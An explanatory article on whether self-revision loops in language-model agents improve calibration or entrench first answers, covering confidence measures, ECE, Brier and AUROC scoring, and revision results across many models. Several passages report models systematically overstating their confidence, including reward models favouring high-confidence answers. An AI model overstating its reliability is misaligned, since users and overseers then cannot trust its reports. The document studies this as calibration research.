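# Whether self-revision improves calibration or entrenches first answers in language-model agents

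## What a revision loop is and where a model's confidence comes from

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine and reading the results. Developers often build these agents to check their own work before handing it over, and to estimate how likely the work is to be right. Checking the work may not make that estimate more accurate.

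Suppose an agent has to find the year a certain bridge opened. It runs two searches and answers 1931 with 70% confidence. Following its instructions, it then reviews its work by rereading the question, its notes and its answer. It opens no new pages and keeps 1931, but raises its confidence to 95%. One case cannot show whether the increase was justified, but a hundred similar cases could. If about 95 of the hundred answers are right, the original confidence was too low and the review corrected it. If about 70 are right, the original confidence was accurate and the review made the agent overconfident.

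Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Entrenchment is keeping a first answer, or becoming more confident in it, when the review produced no evidence to justify doing so. Reviews sometimes change answers too, so whether the answer changed, whether accuracy rose, and whether confidence moved closer to accuracy are separate questions. For example, an agent could correct ten wrong answers, replace ten right answers with wrong ones, and become more confident in all twenty, leaving its accuracy unchanged.

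### Why a model reads its own answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far, called the context, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again for the next token. Many recent models write a long passage of working before they answer. This passage, called the reasoning trace, becomes part of the context for the answer.

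A language model retains nothing between calls. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a memory-less function that takes a prompt and returns an answer without changing the model's parameters. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because software puts the earlier turns back into each new prompt. In an agent, this software is the harness, the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and stores the results. When the model is asked to review its answer, the harness sends it the question, the first answer and an instruction to check that answer, and the model continues that text. The first answer is now part of the input, alongside the search results, and shifts the probabilities of everything the model writes next.

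Earlier output is kept in the context because a model can hardly check a calculation it cannot read. But a mistake enters the context as easily as a correct result. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) calls the outcome a "Spiral of Hallucination". Once an agent has acted on a wrong belief and the harness has recorded the action, the agent starts its next step from the mistake as if it were a fact. In the bridge example, having "1931" in the context could make the model more likely to write "1931" again, regardless of when the bridge opened, though the strength of this effect has to be measured.

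### Three kinds of loop

In a revision loop, a model produces an answer or action, reviews it, and may replace it, once or many times. Designs differ mostly in what triggers a review and what new information, if any, the model receives for the review.

Critique and rewrite is the simplest. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model do all the work. It writes a draft *y*₀ for a task *x*. It then receives the task and the draft with an instruction to criticise the draft in specific terms, and produces feedback *f*₀. For the rewrite it receives the whole history, so that with *M* for the model the general step is

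*y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *f*ₜ).

The loop ends after a set number of rounds, at most four in these experiments, or when the feedback includes a stop signal. This process is intrinsic self-correction, in which the same model revises its answer without new evidence, tool results or outside feedback.

Madaan and colleagues found that self-revision worked very well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. A preference score for GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but on school mathematics GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. They attribute the flat mathematics results to the critique step, where ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances. Since only about 75% of ChatGPT's first answers were right, it must have approved at least roughly 19 of every 25 wrong ones. When an outside source told the model whether its answer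 was wrong, the gain rose above five points. These models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The difference between tasks seems more likely to hold, because a reply can be made more engaging in many ways, whereas a model can correct a wrong sum only if it finds the error.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an actor attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a separate language-model call generates a short lesson about what went wrong. The harness stores the lesson, resets the environment and runs the actor again with the last one to three lessons in its context. On ALFWorld, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-only world.

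The source of the failure signal matters for confidence, and Reflexion used several. For the household tasks, a simple rule flagged any run that repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or took more than thirty actions. For programming, the model wrote its own tests. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several Wikipedia pages, a program compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it had failed. The agent then retried only the questions it had got wrong, so it could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. This is a fair test of learning from failure, but it doesn't show how an agent would do if it had to work out for itself whether it had failed. Van Duijn and colleagues list the use of labels that reveal the answer among the faults later researchers found in studies of self-reflection.

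More recent agents use the model's confidence to trigger revision. In the agent that Zhang and colleagues built at Salesforce, the model writes a confidence number and a short explanation with every action, and reconsiders the action if the number falls below a threshold, typically 0.8 or higher. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a threshold to whole attempts. If a web-search agent finishes an attempt with confidence below the threshold, it tries the question again, up to ten attempts in all.

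Revising only low-confidence answers saves a lot of computation, but it relies on the confidence score to select which answers to revise, and the score may not be reliable enough for that. A wrong answer with 95% confidence is left unrevised, so the loop cannot correct the errors with the highest confidence.

### Confidence from token probabilities

A model's confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that it gives to its answer being right or its task succeeding. Nothing in a language model is labelled as that number, but there are four main ways to get it.

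The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it already computes. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. Longer answers get lower products just because they are longer, so researchers often use a per-token average instead, which is 0.88 here. For multiple-choice questions, it is simpler to rescale the model's scores for the option letters to sum to one and use the chosen letter's probability as the confidence.

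Reading confidence from token probabilities takes almost no extra compute, but most commercial services do not expose them. These probabilities measure how predictable the wording of the answer is, given the text before it. That can be a decent guide to correctness when little text comes before the answer, but it is a much weaker one after a reasoning trace. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning usually improved accuracy, but it made token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In one example, the correct length was 2 inches and the model answered 3 both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, its confidence in 3 rose as the trace converged on that number, and ended higher than it was without reasoning. The trace already indicates the answer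 by the time the model writes it, so a high probability shows only that the answer agrees with the trace.

*Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) treats this as a practical problem for text models too. It leaves the answer tokens out of the score because they mostly restate a conclusion the trace has already reached. A revision prompt that contains the first answer should have a similar effect, since it also gives the answer away in advance. This is an inference from the image experiments, which did not test revision loops directly.

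### Confidence the model states

The second way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. An instruction modelled on the one Ou and colleagues gave their web agent might read: "Give a short, clear answer. Below it, write a whole number from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be correct. Add no explanation." The number the model gives is its stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. This method is the usual choice for agents because it works with any model that follows instructions, uses few tokens, and applies to the answer as a whole rather than its individual words.

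Researchers disagree about what a model's stated confidence measures. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that the number is just more generated text, because a model has learned how people express confidence, not how often it is right. Experiments inside models suggest that the number reflects more than this. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B at chosen points in the text. They found a confidence signal at the line break directly after the answer, before the point where the model gives its rating. When they transplanted the activations at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated rating fell, although the question and the answer stayed the same. The signal also explained variation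 in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. So the number draws on some evaluation of the answer, at least in a model answering short questions without a reasoning trace.

In models of this type, later text cannot change the activations at an earlier position, so a revision loop does not alter what the model stored just after "1931" as long as the harness leaves the earlier text in place. If the model's stated confidence rises from 70 to 95 the second time it is asked, the cause must be the text in between or the wording of the second request. The text in between may contain a real check or only a restatement.

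A model's stated confidence loses much of its internal signal, however good that signal is. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token-probability confidence in 30 models. On individual questions in eight classification tasks, the two were very weakly correlated, at 0.135 on average. Token probabilities have faults too, so the weak correlation does not show which measure is wrong. But Zhang and colleagues at Dartmouth also found that many models give nearly every answer a similar, high score, so the scores cannot be used to separate good answers from bad ones.

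Other studies also find that models' stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer trivia questions and choose among ten confidence bands. It put more than 80% of its answers in the bands centred on 85% and 95%, and got 72% right. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be far larger on hard questions, where *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Stated confidence also had higher calibration error than token probabilities there, but this difference mostly disappeared on easier benchmarks. The response format also affects overconfidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number,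 and in 14% when it could answer in words.

Training explains part of this. Developers commonly tune a model against a reward model, a second network that imitates human preferences. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached either a high or a low confidence score to otherwise identical responses. The reward models they tested consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even for responses that human raters had rejected. A model tuned on such rewards learns to state high confidence. Rewarding only correct answers does not fix this, because the stated confidence then has no effect on the reward. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfident models of those compared, while rewards that penalise the squared gap between stated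 confidence and outcome produced well-calibrated ones. Overconfidence therefore depends on how a model was trained, and confidence figures from one model may not hold for another.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the internal mechanisms behind high stated confidence in two small models, each with about three billion parameters. They took questions the models had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer in the context with the right one, and asked for confidence again. Confidence rose in some cases, barely moved in others, and in the rest fell sharply, meaning that the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. The researchers used the cases where confidence fell to locate a small set of internal components that raise stated confidence. Adjusting those components in the Qwen model cut the average gap between confidence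 and accuracy from 0.49 to 0.11 on one set of factual questions. Giving every answer the same suitably low confidence would also close that gap, so the reduction does not prove that the adjusted scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The cases where confidence fell are more interesting for revision, because they look like a small-scale version of entrenchment. However, the researchers selected for these cases, so the experiment does not show how common they are in ordinary use.

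If a model usually reports confidence of around 90% or 95%, then the move from 70% to 95% in the bridge example may be just a return to its usual range.

### Agreement among samples

A model can give different answers to the same question because software can pick each token with some randomness. The third method runs the question several times, say ten, and takes the share of runs that give the most common answer as the model's confidence. If eight of the ten runs agree, the confidence is 0.8. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires ten answers instead of one, which is a serious drawback for an agent that spends an hour on each attempt. With free-text answers, someone also has to decide which ones mean the same thing, usually with another model.

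In the image experiments of Welch and colleagues, agreement between sampled answers was a more reliable measure of confidence than token probabilities, and it often improved when the models reasoned. This is probably because separate reasoning traces can reach different answers, so comparing them reveals uncertainty that a single trace no longer shows.

Agreement between samples measures stability, though, so a mistake the model makes every time looks like certainty. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated such errors by drawing 15 samples per question and keeping the wrong answers on which every sample agreed. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. On science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a measure based on agreement scored 0.88 on ordinary, inconsistent errors and 0.46 on consistent ones.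 The score for token probabilities also fell, from 0.82 to 0.63. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. If that holds for today's much larger models, agreement misses a growing share of the errors that remain.

Although a revision loop somewhat resembles repeated sampling, agreement between successive drafts is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples. The model sees its previous answer when it reviews a draft, but not when it generates a separate sample, so an answer that survives four reviews should not be counted as confirmed four times.

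### Judges and probes

The last method takes the assessment out of the answering model's hands, at least partly. A judge is a model that reads the question and the answer and says whether the answer is right. One common version turns the verdict into a number by comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies:

confidence = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no)).

The judge can be the answering model in a fresh call, which takes little compute but has the same blind spots, or a different model, which takes more compute. In both cases the confidence is the judge's and reflects any faults the judge has. The method also requires access to the probabilities.

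A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its developer needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong and the activations recorded with them. Most outside users of commercial models can't build one because they don't have access to the activations. Running a probe takes very little computation. It detects whatever in the activations correlated with correctness in the training data, and it can recover information missing from the model's stated confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), probes scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on the ranking measure for items where stated confidence was near chance.

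Probes transfer less well to new subjects. On the consistent errors that Tan and colleagues collected from Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained and tested on science questions scored 0.79, while one trained on trivia and tested on science scored 0.73. Adding a second probe, which read a different model's activations as it processed the same answer, raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.83. The second model helps because it tends to make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. A reviewer from another model family can therefore catch errors that a model would miss when rereading its own work.

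### Before, during and after the work

What an agent's stated confidence measures depends on when the agent is asked for it. Before the work starts, it is a forecast of whether the agent can do that sort of task. Partway through, the forecast also takes account of progress so far. Afterwards, it is a judgment of the finished product, made with the agent's own work in its context. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked at all three points and found overconfidence throughout, with some agents predicting 77% success and achieving 22%. Forecasts made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than the standard review afterwards, despite being based on strictly less information, though the difference was not always significant.

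Prompts that request a confidence rating after the model has answered also differ. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes the model's earlier answer, identifies it as the model's own, and offers ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Attributing the same answer to a stranger would change the question slightly and could change the rating.

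Two confidence figures can therefore show a change in confidence only when both concern the same thing. In the bridge example, the agent gave both figures after answering, and both were about 1931. If the review had replaced 1931 with 1933, the 70% and the 95% would have referred to different answers, and the difference between them would not show that the agent had become surer of either one.

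## How calibration and entrenchment are scored

Researchers score confidence over many questions with known answers. Many studies report the same three scores, and a revision loop can improve one while making another worse.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, for example one bin for every ten percentage points. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formula as

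ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accₘ − confₘ|,

where *N* is the number of answers, *n*ₘ the number in bin *m*, and accₘ and confₘ that bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gets 40 of 50 answers right at 0.9 confidence and 30 of 50 right at 0.6. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05. A perfect score is zero.

A model can have zero calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right on 60% of the questions and reports 0.60 for every one, all its answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) describes this kind of classifier as perfectly calibrated but useless. An agent that retries low-confidence answers would gain nothing from these scores, since any threshold would select either all the answers or none.

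On small test sets, a model can get a better ECE by reporting the same confidence for every answer than by reporting the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) analyses this flaw. Suppose a model knows the exact probability that each answer is right, and its 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins. With ten answers per bin, chance alone moves each bin's accuracy about 0.10 away from the true probability, so the ECE is about 0.10. A model that is right half the time and always reports 0.5 has all 100 answers in one bin, where chance mostly averages out, and its ECE is about 0.04. A review that pushed every answer to the same confidence could therefore lower ECE while removing information about which answers are more likely to be right.

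The ECE also depends on the number of bins, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes. Suppose all 50 answers with a confidence of 0.82 are correct, but only 35 of 50 answers with a confidence of 0.88 are correct. Bins ten points wide group all 100 answers together, so average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85 and the ECE is zero. Bins five points wide separate the two groups, and the ECE is 0.18.

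ECE also does not show whether confidence is too high or too low, which matters when testing whether a review makes a model too sure. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used a related score that compares a model's confidence with an ideal reasoner's and keeps the sign of the difference.

### Brier score

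The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

Brier = (1 / *N*) × Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²,

where *c*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 0.9 confidence, a right answer contributes 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one 0.81. Lower is better.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a model gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. The model that reports 0.60 for everything scores 0.24. If it could report 0.9 for its right answers and 0.1 for its wrong ones, it would score 0.01.

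The Brier score mixes confidence with accuracy, which is a weakness when studying revision. If every answer has the same confidence *c* and the accuracy is *a*, the score equals (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). Only the first term measures calibration. The second falls from 0.24 to 0.16 when accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, so a revision that corrects many answers can improve the Brier score even if the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same.

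### AUROC

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the ranking score that Tan and colleagues used for consistent errors. With ties counted as half, it is

AUROC = *P*(*c*⁺ > *c*⁻) + ½ *P*(*c*⁺ = *c*⁻),

where *c*⁺ is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and *c*⁻ that of a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

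AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to each of its 60 right answers and 0.75 to each of its 40 wrong ones. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.33. An agent that retries answers below a confidence threshold of 0.85 would retry exactly the wrong ones, while a threshold of 0.70 would lead it to retry none. A review that raises every confidence by ten points leaves AUROC unchanged, so AUROC cannot detect a uniform rise in confidence.

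AUROC is also unreliable when stated confidences cluster near the top of the scale. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports scores between 0.53 and 0.68 for small models, but where 87% to 97% of responses were at the ceiling, the ranking came from the few that were not. Yoon and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions can inflate the score because the options give models a clue that an open question would not. Some models tended to report 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options and 85% when it was not.

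Revision can lower AUROC even when no confidence changes, because it changes which answers are wrong. If a review fixes the errors that were easiest to spot, the remaining ones are harder to separate from right answers.

### Temperature scaling

Developers can correct some miscalibration afterwards, without retraining the model. The method that Guo and colleagues recommend, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores for the possible answers by a single number *T* before converting them to probabilities:

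confidence = maxₖ exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where *z*ₖ is the score for option *k*. Developers choose *T* on separate questions with known answers, and a value above 1 lowers confidence. With two options whose scores differ by 3, confidence is 0.95 at *T* = 1 and 0.71 at *T* = 3.3, the value Kumaran and colleagues chose for Google's Gemma 3 12B on questions about the latitudes of cities. The highest-scoring option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. In one image classifier, Guo and colleagues cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% this way. With two options, the order of the confidences stays the same too, so temperature scaling cannot improve AUROC.

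*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) argues that temperature scaling makes comparisons between models more informative because it removes a general bias that can hide other differences. The same applies to comparing confidence before and after a review. If correcting each stage separately removes the difference in ECE, the review mainly shifted the level of confidence. Temperature scaling doesn't work on stated confidence, which has no underlying scores to divide, but developers can replace each stated figure with the accuracy of past answers that were given the same figure.

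### The four transitions

Because these scores don't show which answers a revision changed, researchers grade the answer to each question before and after revision. This gives four transitions: right to right, right to wrong (a harmful flip), wrong to right (a recovery) and wrong to wrong. The harm rate *h* is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. The recovery rate *r* is the share of initially wrong answers that become right.

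With *N* questions and initial accuracy *a*, the model starts with *aN* right answers and (1 − *a*)*N* wrong ones. Revision adds *r*(1 − *a*)*N* right answers and removes *haN*. Dividing the difference by *N* gives

accuracy change = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, and Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, both use this identity. It follows from counting, so it holds for any model and any set of questions. Revision raises accuracy only if

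*r* / *h* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

The right-hand side rises from 1.5 at 60% accuracy to 9 at 90%, because a more accurate model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. At 95% it is 19, and Reitich points out that a harm rate above 1 in 19 would then lower accuracy even if the review repaired every error.

Results from *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, fit this pattern. When five models without long reasoning traces tried to correct their own answers, they changed 342 right answers to wrong ones and 233 wrong answers to right ones. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions but only 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer right answers to lose.

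Accuracy alone does not determine the two rates. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one review. Reitich shows that these totals fit anything from no recoveries and 8 harmful flips to recovery of all 9 wrong answers and 17 harmful flips.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and gives every answer 0.70 confidence. It then reviews its work, correcting 8 of the 40 wrong answers and changing 3 of the 60 right ones to wrong, so *r* is 0.20 and *h* is 0.05. Their ratio is 4, above the required 1.5, and accuracy rises by 0.40 × 0.20 − 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.05. After the review, the model gives every answer 0.90 confidence.

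| | First answers | After revision | Revised answers, confidence left at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Confidence | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each ECE is a single subtraction because all the answers share one bin. The first Brier score is (60 × 0.3² + 40 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.25, and the second is (65 × 0.1² + 35 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.29. The last column shows the effect of the new answers alone, which would have improved both scores. The rise in confidence outweighed that improvement, so the review made the model more accurate but worse calibrated. AUROC stays at 0.50 because all the answers within each stage have the same confidence.

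If the model had started at 90% accuracy with the same two rates, it would have lost 2.5 points. It might still gain by reviewing only its low-confidence answers. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, extend the identity to this case by multiplying each term by the share of wrong or right answers that the threshold selects. With these rates, the share of wrong answers selected would have to be more than 2.25 times the share of right ones. Confidence scores that do not separate wrong answers from right ones cannot meet this condition, even if their ECE is low.

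Over several rounds, the same rates would move accuracy towards *r* / (*r* + *h*), here 80%, whether the model started at 60% or at 90%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this limit and reports that Llama 3 8B reached the same final accuracy from different starting points. The calculation assumes that the rates stay constant across rounds. Comparing only the first and last answers also misses reversals in between. In the mathematics system *BiVerify* (2026), 288 initially wrong answers became right at some stage, but 27 of them were wrong again at the end.

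### Three signs of entrenchment

The most visible sign of entrenchment is an answer that does not change after review. Another is confidence that rises although the review found no new evidence. The least obvious is a change whose direction was predictable from the first answer and its confidence. If a model's first confidence already reflects everything it knows, a review should not raise or lower it on average. For example, a useful check might move confidence from 0.70 to 0.90 two-thirds of the time and to 0.30 the rest of the time, which averages 0.70. If confidence reliably rises after confident first answers, the review is probably reinforcing the first belief instead of testing it.

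An unchanged answer is weak evidence of entrenchment by itself, because a model should keep a right answer. If 90 of 100 answers were right, a perfect reviewer would leave those 90 alone. Comparing how often a model keeps right answers with how often it keeps wrong ones is more informative. The model in the worked example kept 95% of its right answers, and 80% of its wrong answers stayed wrong. Some of those failures may not be entrenchment, because a model can also replace a wrong answer with a different wrong one. In *MatSciBench*, 56% of the answers that stayed wrong were simple repeats, while in 28% of cases the model switched to a different wrong answer.

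Rising confidence can also be justified, as the bridge example showed. The accuracy of the answers the model kept shows how large a rise the review justifies. Suppose that in the worked example all 32 answers that stayed wrong were also unchanged. The model then kept 89 answers, of which 57, or 64%, were right, compared with 60% of all first answers. Surviving the review was therefore weak evidence that an answer was right. It justified a rise of about four points, but the model's confidence rose by twenty.

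Predictable change is ambiguous because it can come from a bad first estimate or a bad review. If a model always starts at 70% confidence and is right 95% of the time, a review that always raises its confidence to 95% is predictable but improves calibration. A model that never changes its answer or its confidence shows no predictable change, even if it is stuck on a wrong answer. A convincing case for entrenchment therefore needs more than one sign of it, along with the accuracy of the answers.

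### What a fair test compares

The simplest test compares the revised answer with the unrevised first answer. This is fair only if the first prompt was as informative as the review prompt. Huang and colleagues reran a writing task on which self-correction had appeared to raise the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, first answers scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. The earlier gain had come from the better instructions in the review prompt. Zhang notes that if a loop reviews only some answers, comparing it with one that revises every answer shows whether the selection helped.

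Revision also uses more tokens than a single answer, and extra computation can raise accuracy by itself. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) therefore compares revision with repeated fresh attempts that use the same number of generated tokens, taking the most common answer from those attempts. On competition mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 66.7% both with a single answer and after three rounds of Self-Refine, the critique-and-rewrite loop, so revision looked harmless. Fresh attempts with the same number of tokens scored 73.0%. Across 36 such comparisons, no method reliably beat fresh attempts. All the models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

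The result does not always hold. *CoRefine* (2026), a system that uses confidence to guide refinement, beat a vote among 20 attempts by 11.7 points on one hard mathematics set while using nearly the same number of tokens. Revision can also use fewer tokens when the review brings in new evidence. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), models that received error messages from their failed programs used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than fresh attempts, and three of the four models solved at least as many problems.

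Fresh attempts also matter for measuring entrenchment, because they show how often the answer would have changed anyway. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) found in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that on multiple-choice mathematics, self-revision was no better than generating another answer for four of five models, and slightly worse for the fifth. If a model gives the same answer in nine of ten fresh attempts, keeping it in nine of ten reviews is not evidence that seeing the first answer had any effect. A closer control is to repeat the review prompt with the first answer hidden, as Kumaran and colleagues did.

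Finally, to count the transitions, researchers need results for the same questions before and after revision, marked by the same rule. Even then, marking software usually marks a response wrong if it cannot find the final answer in the text, so a second response with a readable, correct answer looks like a recovery. Chen and colleagues separated these cases from changes between two readable answers. In a small check on two much larger models, accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points, but changes between readable answers contributed no net gain.

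Using the same questions also reduces random error, but small tests can still miss small differences. With 150 questions, Mirzaei could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points or more. In the worked example, 8 answers went from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur in about 23% of tests, so the five-point gain could easily be due to chance.

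## Asking 29 models to reconsider without new information

The models of 2023 did badly at intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer without new information. When Huang and colleagues tested it, accuracy fell on nearly every test. GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds of review on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, one round cut its accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

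Earlier studies had reported gains on the same question sets but, like Reflexion on HotpotQA, they used the correct answers to make the model retry only the questions it got wrong. GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA this way, but random guessing on the retries would have brought it to about 88%. The model started with 24.2% of its answers wrong. A random pick among the four remaining options would correct a quarter of those, adding about 6 points, and a second pick among the last three would add another 6.

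Without access to the correct answers, GPT-3.5 kept its mathematics answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed its final answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also suspected that the review prompt pushed models towards a different option in CommonsenseQA, where the wrong options often sound relevant.

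Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, mostly blame the prompt. One of the 2023 prompts told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. Their neutral version asked the model to verify whether the response was the most appropriate one and to give reasons. They also set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always picked the most probable next token. Across six question sets, GPT-4 Turbo's initial answers scored 89.1%. Revision lowered the score to 80.5% with the "find problems" wording and raised it to 89.7% with the neutral wording.

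With the neutral prompt, each of the four models in the main comparison gained an average of only 0.6 to 1.1 points. GPT-3.5's gain on CommonsenseQA was 0.08 points, which is one question out of 1,221. The neutral prompt removed most of the harm, but gains this small don't show that the models could find many of their own mistakes.

### Gains and losses across 82 settings

In September 2026, Zhang reported a much larger test with 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The test used GSM8K and two sets of yes-or-no questions. BoolQ's questions are about a short passage, and Corr2Cause's are about whether stated correlations support a causal claim. Each setting pairs one model with one task, and a few pairs are missing, which leaves 82 settings.

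Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, or 39 of the 82. Many of these losses were small. On BoolQ, 12 of the 20 were under one point. Four settings show how differently the recoveries and harmful flips can combine:

| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers recovered | Right answers spoiled | Recovery rate ÷ harm rate | Ratio needed to break even | Change in points |
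|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 of 1,089 | 44 of 230 | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 130 of 270 | 44 of 1,049 | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 96 of 463 | 40 of 2,807 | 14.6 | 6.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 of 349 | 159 of 2,921 | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |

The two Llama models each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the larger one, Llama-3.1-70B. The smaller model still gained 25.5 points of accuracy while the larger one lost accuracy, because the larger model started with many more right answers. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 answers, so to break even it could have changed at most 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones.

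The Corr2Cause figures need more caution. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored exactly 84.77% before and after revision, and Qwen3-4B also started at 84.77%, which suggests that all three gave the same answer, presumably "no", to every question. No model scored above 85.3% at either stage, so high accuracy on this task may reflect little more than a tendency to answer "no". Qwen3-Coder-30B made the largest gain in the study on Corr2Cause, rising from 56.1% to 83.7%. The review prompt asked models to reconsider whether the correlations logically supported the claim, and much of that gain may be a shift towards "no".

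Zhang also compared five review prompts on BoolQ, using 11 models and keeping their first answers fixed. One prompt was a neutral double-check, two urged the model to keep its answer, and two urged it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Urging the model more strongly to switch added more harmful flips than recoveries. The neutral prompt still somewhat favored keeping the first answer, because it told the model to change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it.

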